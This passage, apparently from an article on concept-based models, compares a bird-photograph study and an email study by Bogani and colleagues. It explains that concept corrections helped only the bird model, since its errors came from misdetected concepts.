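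The bird photographs were also easier to check than most. Bogani and colleagues chose pictures that showed every relevant part of the bird, and they checked the concept labels. This avoided a problem found by the audit of the same collection, which was that some labels described features hidden from view. Users of a real system would have to deal with photographs in which the bird's position hides relevant parts.

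Another difference between the tasks may explain why changing concepts seemed to help only with birds. On test data, the email model was right 92.3 per cent of the time with its own concept values and about 93 per cent of the time with the labelled ones, so even correcting every concept would have barely improved its accuracy. The bird model went from 81.4 to 100 per cent, so its mistakes came from misdetected concepts, which a person looking at the photograph could correct. Engineers can make this comparison before recruiting participants. If correct concepts barely improve the model, there is little reason to expect that letting people correct them will help.
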